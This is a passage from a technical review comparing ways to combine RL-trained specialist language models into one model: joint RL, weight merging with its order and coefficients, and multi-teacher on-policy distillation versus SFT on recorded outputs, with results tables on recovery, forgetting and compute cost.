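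Tsymboi and colleagues describe joint RL as a fragile search for the right balance, but the sweep only partly supports this. With the same starting checkpoint and budget, changing the share of function calls from 80% to 50% moved function-calling scores by little more than a point and instruction following by about two, with no steady trend. The starting checkpoint and the choice of domains mattered much more than the ratio. The sweep shows where joint RL struggled, but it included no merged 8B model, so it doesn't show that merging would have done better at that size.

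### Merge order and coefficients

Merging also has settings to tune, including the merge order and the coefficients. T-Tech's best recipe first merged the instruction and function-calling specialists, using different coefficients for different parts of the network, then merged the result with the general specialist. Tsymboi and colleagues repeated each merge order with five sets of specialist checkpoints.

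| Specialist merged last | Internal requests | Instruction following, Russian | Function calling, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 69.0 | 79.8 | 65.7 |
| Function calling | 65.1 | 77.0 | 61.3 |
| Instruction following | 66.0 | 77.7 | 64.4 |

Merging in the wrong order lowered scores on Russian function calling by up to 4.5 points, nearly as much as the gap between joint RL and the merge. Some of this loss may come from the coefficients rather than the order itself. With an ordinary weighted average, two equal merges in a row give the last specialist half the total weight and the others a quarter each, so changing the order can change a specialist's weight even when the coefficients stay the same.

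Merging all three specialists at once did worse. The best TIES merge scored 63.8 on internal requests and a three-way version of SLERP scored 64.4, both below the shared SFT model's 66.0. A short round of SFT after the best merge slightly lowered instruction following and function calling, so T-Tech left it out. The developers have no general rule for choosing the order or coefficients for other specialists.

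### Why the findings on interference conflict

*To Mix or To Merge* found little interference between domains, and its joint model scored about as well as the best merge. T-Tech's joint models had clear performance losses. The two studies differ in several ways, and no experiment has varied these differences one at a time.

Learned rewards are one possible cause. *To Mix or To Merge* used only rewards that a program could check in its RL, whereas T-Tech needed a reward model for general requests. At 8B, adding general requests to training on function calls and instructions cut instruction following from 80.1 to 68.7. But learned rewards cannot be the whole explanation, because training on those two domains alone had already lowered English function calling by 6.7 points, and their rewards relied mainly on programs.

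The evidence that the starting checkpoint matters is better. The same two domains harmed function calling when T-Tech started from shared SFT and improved it when the run started from the general specialist. The broad SFT before RL in *To Mix or To Merge* may have had a similar effect. A model that already handles every domain fairly well may need smaller changes in RL, which would make conflicts between domains less likely.

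Training length could also matter. The joint model in *To Mix or To Merge* trained for 2.5 times as many steps as each specialist, and T-Tech's best joint runs also had the larger budget. A short joint run may appear to suffer from interference between tasks when it has only seen too few examples of each. Zhang and colleagues used nearly equal budgets, training one joint robot model for 600 RL steps and 18 specialists for 610 steps in total. Joint RL reached 60.7% success, while five standard ways of merging the specialists reached 52.3% to 62.8%. A method that chose which specialists to merge for each task reached 74.1%, but it works partly like a router.

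The language of the tasks probably worsened T-Tech's problem without causing it. Joint RL from shared SFT trailed the merge by 5.1 points on Russian function calling and 1.9 on English. However, the specialist had gained more than twice as much in Russian, so joint RL had a larger gain to recover. It recovered 32% of the specialist's gain in Russian and 49% in English.

The amount of tuning also differed. T-Tech searched merge orders and coefficients at 32B, but chose its joint-training settings mainly at 8B and ran only the strongest one from each starting checkpoint at 32B. More joint tuning at 32B might have narrowed the gap. Of these explanations, the starting checkpoint and the training budget have the most direct support, and a team can easily vary both in a short joint run before giving up on pooling.

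### When merging fails

Badly chosen merging coefficients can erase a skill even when the average score improves. In *No Pain, More Gain*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained five 4B specialists from one checkpoint. Merging them with equal coefficients of 0.2 improved on the starting model in medicine, law, finance and instruction following. But the merged model solved only 1 of 114 telecom support tasks, compared with 6 for the starting model and 76 for the tool-use specialist. The average over the five benchmarks still rose by 5.5 points. When the coefficients summed to 2.1, with 0.8 for tool use, the merged model solved 15 of the telecom tasks.

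A sweep with two specialists shows how suddenly a skill can disappear.

| Medical coefficient | Instruction coefficient | Medical questions | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 73.4 | 79.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 75.6 | 79.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 77.4 | 64.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 80.0 | 49.9 |

Lowering the instruction coefficient from 0.8 to 0.6 did not reduce the score, but lowering it to 0.4 reduced the score by 15 points. Testing only a half-and-half merge would not show how close the model was to that drop.

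Overlapping skills can also cause losses, because two specialists may have learned different responses to similar requests. That could explain why T-Tech's merge kept so little of the instruction specialist's gain, since many general requests also contain formatting rules. However, similarity between subjects does not reliably predict losses. In *To Mix or To Merge*, adding the mathematics specialist to the coding specialist lowered one coding score from 65.0 to 60.4, while adding the agent specialist raised it to 66.5.

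Small models may be harder to merge, but size alone does not determine how well a merge works. Yadav and colleagues found that merges performed worse than pooled training on both the smaller and the larger models they tested, and that sign conflicts became more common as they added specialists. At 4B parameters, Kim and colleagues' equal merge lost almost all ability to use tools, while most of the merges in *To Mix or To Merge* matched the specialists.

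To detect these failures, a team should check the merged model's normalised score on each specialist's task separately. It should also count malformed tool calls, because T-Tech saw occasional format errors in them after merging. If a skill is missing, the team can find which specialist is responsible by repeating the merge with a different specialist left out each time, which takes no training. It can then try a few sets of merging coefficients on validation tasks to see whether a different balance restores the skill.

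Internal measurements may help locate the cause. Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues, in *Resolving Interference (RI)*, define interference as the drift of a merged model's internal representations from those of its specialists. A team can measure this drift on ordinary prompts without knowing the correct answers. If the drift is large on browsing prompts and small on repair prompts, the browsing specialist's coefficient is the first to raise.

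## Distilling specialists into one model

Merging takes almost no compute, but a small change in the coefficients can erase a skill. Distillation takes more compute because it trains the combined model (the student) to behave like each specialist (the teachers) on that specialist's own tasks. The specialists' weights stay fixed. The student can either train on outputs the specialists generated in advance, which is ordinary SFT, or generate its own outputs for the specialists to score.

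### How multi-teacher on-policy distillation works

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) uses the student's own attempts. Ma and colleagues, who developed the method at Xiaomi, divide it into three stages:

1. Fine-tune a base model on examples from every domain.
2. Train one specialist per domain from that checkpoint with RL. These runs can proceed in parallel, each with its own rewards and settings.
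3. Return to the checkpoint from stage 1 and train it as the student on prompts from all the domains. The student writes an attempt at each prompt, and the software sends it to the specialist for that domain. The specialist calculates how probable it would have made each token, and the update moves the student's probabilities towards those values.

A student working on a bug report still needs a sandbox to run its commands, but stage 3 uses no tests or other rewards. The specialist only reads the finished attempt, which is much faster than writing one. When Xie and colleagues timed the method on Qwen3-8B, the specialists' scoring took at most 2.6% of each training step, while the student's attempts took about 90%.

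The training loss is the average, over the student's attempts, of

(1/|y|) · Σₜ Σᵥ π(v) · log(π(v) / π_d(v))

where |y| is the number of tokens in the attempt, t runs over those tokens and v over the whole vocabulary. π(v) is the probability the student gives to token v at that point, and π_d(v) is the probability from the specialist for domain d. The inner sum is the reverse KL divergence. It is zero when the two models agree and large when the student favours tokens that the specialist considers unlikely.

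The software does not need the whole inner sum. It can treat the problem as RL and give each token the student wrote, yₜ, the advantage

Aₜ = log π_d(yₜ) − log π(yₜ)

Suppose the student has just seen a test fail. It gives a probability of 0.7 to editing the file, 0.2 to searching the project and 0.1 to running the test again. The repair specialist gives these actions 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. If each action is a single token, the advantages are:

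| Token the student writes | Student | Specialist | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0.7 | 0.3 | log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 |
| Search | 0.2 | 0.6 | log(0.6/0.2) = +1.10 |
| Run again | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The update makes the student's choice less likely if it writes "edit" and more likely if it writes "search". The average advantage, weighted by the student's own probabilities, is −0.37. This is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, 0.37, so raising the average advantage lowers the loss.

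GRPO gives every token in a failed repair the same negative advantage, even tokens in sensible steps. MOPD calculates the advantage separately for each token, so the student can learn which of its decisions the specialist would have made differently. Ma and colleagues limit the advantage to between −5 and +5, which a token reaches when the specialist's and student's probabilities for it differ by a factor of about 150.

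### Training on recorded outputs instead

SFT on recorded outputs treats the specialist's tokens as the correct answers. If the specialist searched the project in the example above, the loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61, and training raises the probability of searching.

The main difference from MOPD is that recordings contain only situations the specialist reached. If the student later makes a mistake that the specialist would have avoided, it has no example of how to continue, and one error can lead to others. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. MOPD avoids it by training the student on its own attempts, including its mistakes.

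However, MOPD has to generate new attempts throughout training, which requires a live environment for agent tasks. SFT can reuse one set of recordings for every training run and hyperparameter search. The team can also discard recordings of failed attempts before training, a step called rejection sampling.

### Xiaomi's comparison

In June 2026, Ma and colleagues compared MOPD with five other ways of building one model from the same data or specialists. All started from the same fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table gives normalised scores, and its last column gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

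| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software | Average | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPD | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.937 | 50.4 |
| Joint RL | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.882 | 48.8 |
| Merge by task arithmetic | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.857 | 48.8 |
| SFT on recorded outputs | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.824 | 45.8 |
| Sequential RL | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.775 | 47.8 |
| Merge by plain averaging | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.328 | 39.6 |

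MOPD had the best average and the most even results. Its lead over joint RL on SWE-bench Verified was only eight tasks out of 500, and in mathematics the two differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. The experiment shows that MOPD can preserve nearly all of what three specialists learned, but it is weak evidence that MOPD beats joint RL. *To Mix or To Merge* found a similarly small difference between its distilled and joint models.

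SFT on recorded outputs did worst in software, where it solved 23 fewer tasks than MOPD. This is consistent with exposure bias, since a repair can take 50 rounds, but poor tuning could also explain it. Ma and colleagues list batch sizes for joint RL and MOPD, but give neither a batch size nor a learning rate for SFT.

MOPD's final stage also needed fewer attempts than joint RL. It reached the specialists' level in instruction following after about 25,000 attempts in that domain, and in software after about 30,000, while joint RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 per domain to come close. However, the three specialists had already trained on about 500,000 attempts in total, roughly as many as the whole joint run. MOPD's final stage adds to that total, so the method saves attempts only for a team that already has its specialists.

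In a second round, Ma and colleagues trained new mathematics and instruction-following specialists starting from the distilled model, then distilled them back into it. The average rose from 0.937 to 0.986. No joint run received the same extra training, so some of the gain may come from more RL.

### Why the teachers should share the student's starting point

Distilling from a stronger teacher can give worse results. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics, and changed nothing else. The student's average on the two mathematics benchmarks was 50.0% before distillation. It rose to 58.4% with the original specialist as teacher, but fell to 48.6% with the larger model.

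The larger model's probabilities were too different from the student's. At the start of training, the reverse KL divergence was about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the specialist. Many of the student's tokens therefore had large negative advantages, which discouraged those tokens but provided little information about better ones. The student's outputs also became less varied.

Another version of the loss compares the two models' probabilities for the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, instead of only the token the student wrote. With the original specialists, it worked nearly as well as the standard version, averaging 0.909. With the outside teacher, training collapsed around step 18 and mathematics accuracy fell below 1%.

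Outside teachers do not always cause such damage. Xie and colleagues used specialists trained from Qwen3-8B to teach the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, and MOPD still recovered about three-quarters of the available gain. A team can measure the divergence on a few hundred of the student's attempts before committing to a teacher.

### How laboratories use specialists and distillation

MOPD is already common in large models. Xie and colleagues list GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it. DeepSeek-V4's specialists were each trained with GRPO in their own domain. Two coding models, Qwen3-Coder-Next and KAT-Coder-V2, were also each distilled from separate domain experts. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash were instead trained with SFT on their specialists' recorded outputs.

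One specialist can cover several tasks. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a 397B scientific model distilled from two experts that started from the same SFT checkpoint. One trained by joint RL on a range of reasoning tasks, and the other trained on agent work in coding, terminal and general environments. The developers therefore pooled tasks they expected to train well together and separated the two groups they expected to conflict.

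*IQuest-Q1* (2026) divides agent work into four experts: terminal use and web development, work across several harnesses, long coding and cybersecurity tasks, and general agent tasks. It combines MOPD with weight merging at several stages. To avoid keeping all four teachers in GPU memory, the system loads one at a time and fetches the next teacher's weights while the current one scores.

Published evidence for choosing this route over joint RL is limited, given how popular it is. Ma and colleagues compare the two directly, but only on the 30B model. They also used MOPD for MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. The distilled model matched or beat the specialists on five of seven benchmarks and solved 73.4% of SWE-bench Verified, against 74.2% for the specialist and 67.8% before distillation. Those results don't include a joint RL model for comparison.

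*Intern-S2-Preview* justifies training separate experts on the grounds that joint training on very different reasoning and agent tasks can cause conflicts and waste some of the training signal. *IQuest-Q1* compares its finished model with other companies' models, so its results do not show whether separate experts helped.

Laboratories may also choose MOPD for practical reasons. If a reward is faulty, the team restarts one specialist instead of the whole joint run, and groups working on different domains do not have to agree on a schedule. These advantages could justify MOPD even if it scored no better than joint RL.

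### Four distillation methods with equal tuning

In October 2026, Xie and colleagues at Apple and Duke University tested how much of MOPD's reported advantage would remain if the alternatives were tuned equally well. They used four starting models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of specialists. The mixed set covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries. The agent set covered database queries, shopping in WebShop and household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation.

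The comparison also included two methods that fall between SFT and MOPD. Soft-label distillation uses recordings from the specialists but trains the student to match the specialists' full probability distribution at each token. A hybrid method takes the history of a task from a recording and has the student write only the next reply, so it needs no live environment. Each of the four methods had its own learning-rate search and three training runs per setting.

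The table shows results averaged over all eight combinations of starting model and specialist set. Recovery is the percentage of the specialists' total gain that the single model kept. The out-of-domain column shows the change from the starting model on benchmarks outside the specialists' domains.

| Method | Mean recovery | Range | Out-of-domain change, points | GPU-hours on Qwen3-8B, mixed set | GPU-hours on Qwen3-8B, agent set |
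|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint RL | 98.6 | 92.3 to 103.5 | −1.1 | – | – |
| Best weight merge | 92.3 | 77.6 to 101.8 | −2.7 | – | – |
| SFT | 97.0 | 94.7 to 99.0 | −3.6 | 26 | 18 |
| Soft-label | 97.0 | 93.3 to 98.4 | −4.0 | 52 | 26 |
| Hybrid | 96.6 | 94.8 to 98.7 | −3.3 | 161 | 356 |
| MOPD | 97.4 | 95.9 to 99.3 | −2.5 | 383 | 416 |

The four distillation methods recovered almost the same share of the gain, but MOPD used 14.8 times as many training GPU-hours as SFT on the mixed set and 23.1 times as many on the agent set. Recording the specialists' outputs took another 14 GPU-hours for the mixed set and 45 for the agent set. Even with the full time for one set of recordings added to SFT's total, MOPD used about 10 times as many GPU-hours on the mixed set and 7 times as many on the agent set.

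Joint RL did at least as well as distillation on average, and on Qwen3-8B it recovered 102% and 100% of the specialists' gains. It did worse on the 3B Ministral model, recovering about 93% on both sets, compared with 97% to 98% for MOPD. Xie and colleagues give no GPU-hours for joint RL or for training the specialists, so we can't tell from their study which complete route takes the least compute.

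Weight merging worked about as well as distillation on Qwen3-8B but recovered only 87% on average on Qwen3-1.7B. It also did worse on the agent set, where the specialists' skills overlapped more.

### What made SFT competitive

Discarding failed recordings helped SFT much more than it helped MOPD. On Qwen3-8B, it raised SFT's recovery by 6.5 to 7.0 percentage points. For MOPD and the hybrid method, which train on the student's own text, the gain was at most 1.6 points. SFT trains the student to copy the actions in a recording, including the wrong ones, whereas MOPD uses only the recording's prompt.

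Xie and colleagues then repeated four published comparisons in which on-policy distillation had beaten SFT. They tuned the learning rates of both methods and ran SFT only on successful outputs. The table shows on-policy distillation's lead over SFT in percentage points.

| Study | Published lead | Lead after tuning and filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SKD | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| TCOD | 34.3 | 2.8 |
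| ReOPD | 6.0 | 0.1 |

Of the four studies, Open-MOPD is closest to the comparison a team with specialists faces, because it combines specialists in mathematics, code and instruction following, while the others each use a single larger teacher. In Open-MOPD, tuning the learning rate added 1.3 points to the SFT score, and switching to filtered outputs added another 7.0. The new outputs also came from different teachers, so filtering may not account for all of the second gain. For three of the studies, including Open-MOPD, Xie and colleagues tuned on the same benchmarks they reported, which may have inflated the results somewhat.

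They also offer a theoretical reason why SFT might match MOPD despite exposure bias. Let L be the KL divergence between the specialist and the student, added up over all the tokens in an attempt. Then

difference in success rate ≤ √(L/2)

This holds whether the specialist generates the attempts, as in SFT, or the student does, as in MOPD. A student that imitates the recordings closely enough must therefore succeed about as often as the specialist.

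But "closely enough" is a demanding condition. To guarantee a difference of no more than 10 points, L must be at most 0.02. A divergence of 0.0004 per token is only a hundredth of what Ma and colleagues measured at the start of training, yet over an attempt of 1,000 tokens it gives L = 0.4, which allows a difference of up to 45 points. The theorem shows that exposure bias need not be harmful, but the evidence that it did little harm in these tasks comes from the experiments.

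None of those tasks was software repair, where SFT did worst in Ma and colleagues' experiment, so MOPD may still have an advantage on long repairs. Before building the infrastructure for MOPD, a team could test this fairly easily by recording its repair specialist's runs, keeping the successful ones and trying SFT on them at several learning rates.

### Losses outside the specialists' domains

SFT used fewer resources than MOPD but caused somewhat more forgetting. Its out-of-domain score fell by 1.1 points more on average, though not in every case. On the mixed set with Qwen3.5-4B, for example, SFT lost 0.7 points and MOPD lost 2.3.

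The difference was much larger when 8B specialists taught a 1.7B student.

| Method | Recovery, mixed set | Out-of-domain change | Recovery, agent set | Out-of-domain change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.5 | −9.2 | 99.3 | −14.8 |
| MOPD | 77.4 | −2.3 | 73.3 | −3.3 |

SFT made the small student nearly as good as the larger specialists on the agent tasks, but the student lost much of its ability elsewhere. With MOPD, the student kept more of its old abilities but learned less. When the teacher is larger than the student, the choice between the two methods therefore depends on whether the student will also be used for other tasks.

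Wang, Zhou and colleagues examined forgetting more closely in the ByteDance study *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (November 2026). They used Qwen3-8B specialists trained on three mathematics datasets, from school arithmetic to contest problems. They distilled different combinations of the specialists and trained joint RL models on the same combinations of data.

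MOPD and joint RL both improved average scores on the benchmarks closest to the training data. On the harder AMC and AIME contests, the MOPD models averaged 11.2 points below the starting model and the joint RL models averaged 15.7 points below it, so the drop was about 29% smaller with MOPD.

Some of this forgetting follows from how Wang and colleagues classified the benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as outside the training range if at least one of the three specialists lost at least 3% of the starting model's score on it. This rule does not obviously favour MOPD or joint RL, so the comparison between them is more informative than the size of the loss.

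The specialists' own forgetting only partly explains the student's decline. Qwen3-32B was better than the student on most of the tests, but when it served as the teacher, the student still ended 3.0 points below its starting score on the harder contests. In a smaller experiment with artificial arithmetic problems, the student learned less from the teacher on problems outside the teacher's training range. It acquired 93% to 96% of the teacher's improvement on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the teacher had trained on, but only 76% to 86% on problems with 15 to 17 operations.

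The two studies differ on whether joint RL or MOPD causes more forgetting. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, joint RL had the smaller average loss, 1.1 points against 2.5 for MOPD. One likely reason for the difference is that Wang and colleagues' models started with much more contest math ability to lose. Both studies used Qwen3-8B, but it scored about 66% on AIME 2025 in Wang and colleagues' tests and 27% on AIME 2024 in Xie and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues also did little tuning of the mixture ratios or reward balance for either method, and better settings could change which one causes more forgetting.

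### Tasks that combine skills

A model can learn two skills from different teachers and still do poorly on a task that needs both. Wang and colleagues tested three pairs of skills, this time using stronger outside models as teachers. MOPD scored higher than the starting model on nearly all tests of individual skills, but 18% to 24% below the best teacher on the combined tasks.

On SWE-bench Verified, which combines code and function calling, the starting model solved 6.6%, the joint RL model 7.8%, the MOPD model 8.1% and the teacher 9.8%. On a set of questions about large bodies of code, which combines code and long documents, the starting model and the MOPD model both scored 44%, the joint RL model 46% and the better teacher 58%. For mathematics and long documents, MOPD raised one combined score from 55.4 to 60.6 and lowered another from 50.9 to 49.8.

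The comparison with the best teacher may understate how well MOPD would work for a team with its own specialists. The teachers were larger than the student, so some of the gap may reflect the student's size. MOPD averaged only 1.1 points higher than joint RL over the three pairs, and its lead on SWE-bench Verified is about one task. The results give no strong reason to prefer either method for combined skills, but they do show that a team should directly test tasks that need them, such as code repair where the agent must look up documentation on the web.

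Joint RL may have an advantage when its rewards are reliable. In MOPD, the student learns only what the teachers would do, even where they are wrong, whereas RL can reward a correct answer that no teacher would have given. Wang and colleagues showed this with a tiny model that learned two arithmetic operations separately and then had to combine them. MOPD levelled off at 80% to 90% accuracy, and joint RL that began with a short SFT stage eventually passed it. The model was small enough to master the task completely, but a language model learning software repair may not be able to do so.

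### Reducing the losses

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies for forgetting. The simplest was to broaden the training prompts. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, they replaced a tenth of the school-arithmetic prompts with prompts from OpenR1, a more varied mathematics collection. The student then beat the starting model on all five mathematics benchmarks, though the new prompts also brought the training data closer to the harder contests.

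The second remedy adds the starting model as another teacher. Some prompts come from outside the specialists' domains, and on those the student learns to match the starting model's probabilities, using the same loss as before. Wang and colleagues applied this to a student that had learned school arithmetic from a specialist, with coding prompts as the extra data. Scores rose on five of eight out-of-domain benchmarks, and arithmetic accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. On AIME 2025, the score rose from 60.8% to 67.5%, slightly above the starting model's 65.8%.

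The third remedy edits the weights after distillation. For selected weight matrices, let Δ_S be the change in the student and Δ_T the change in its RL-trained teacher, both measured from the starting model. The method finds the rotation R that brings Δ_S as close as possible to Δ_T, then subtracts part of what remains:

W_new = W_student − α(Δ_T − Δ_S R)

Wang and colleagues suggest that the remainder contributes more to forgetting than to the new skill. With α = 0.4, the same student's score on AIME 2025 rose from 60.8% to 65.0%.

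AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so gains of 4 to 7 points amount to one or two problems and could be noise. Using the starting model as a teacher is probably the best remedy to try first, because it needs no new labels or rewards and the team can choose prompts for the abilities it most wants to keep.

### Uneven recovery across domains

MOPD can also recover one specialist's skill more fully than another's. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, recovery differed by no more than 0.05 across the three domains, with 35% of prompts from mathematics, 35% from instruction following and 30% from software. Recovery may be less even with other mixtures. According to *MOPD-Router* (2026), Open-MOPD balances the training budget between domains, and D³-MOPD adjusts the domain schedule during training. Both recovered more of the specialists' gains than basic MOPD did.

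Uneven recovery does not always need a special algorithm. When Xie and colleagues reran on-policy distillation with the Open-MOPD specialists, the student matched the specialists or came within 0.3 points of them in mathematics, code and instruction following. A team can start with a fixed share of prompts for each domain, calculate each domain's normalised score, and draw more prompts from any domain that falls behind.

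*MOPD-Router* addresses a different weakness, which is that one specialist scores the whole attempt. A request to write a program in a fixed format might benefit from both the coding and the instruction-following specialists, and general chat prompts may not belong to any single domain. The method has every specialist score every token, then selects which specialists to use.

Its best rule compares two directions for each specialist i:

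eᵢ = log πᵢ − log π₀

dᵢ = log πᵢ − log π

where π₀ is the model the specialists started from and π is the student. The software calculates both over the student's 16 most likely tokens. The first direction shows what the specialist's training changed, and the second shows how the specialist would correct the student. If the product eᵢ · dᵢ is positive, the correction reflects something the specialist learned in training, and the method uses it. If no specialist passes this test, the student learns nothing from that token.

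With 4B students and specialists in mathematics, code and instruction following, this rule averaged 53.8 over nine benchmarks on a dataset without domain labels, compared with 47.9 when every specialist had equal influence. On a dataset with labels, the rule beat the standard method of one specialist per prompt by an average of 4.0 points, even though it did not use the labels.

The rule requires probabilities from every specialist and from the starting model, so a team with three specialists needs four scoring passes for each attempt instead of one. This should add little to the total time if scoring takes as small a share of it as Xie and colleagues measured. The rule also requires all the specialists to share a vocabulary and a starting model, so a specialist from another source cannot be used.
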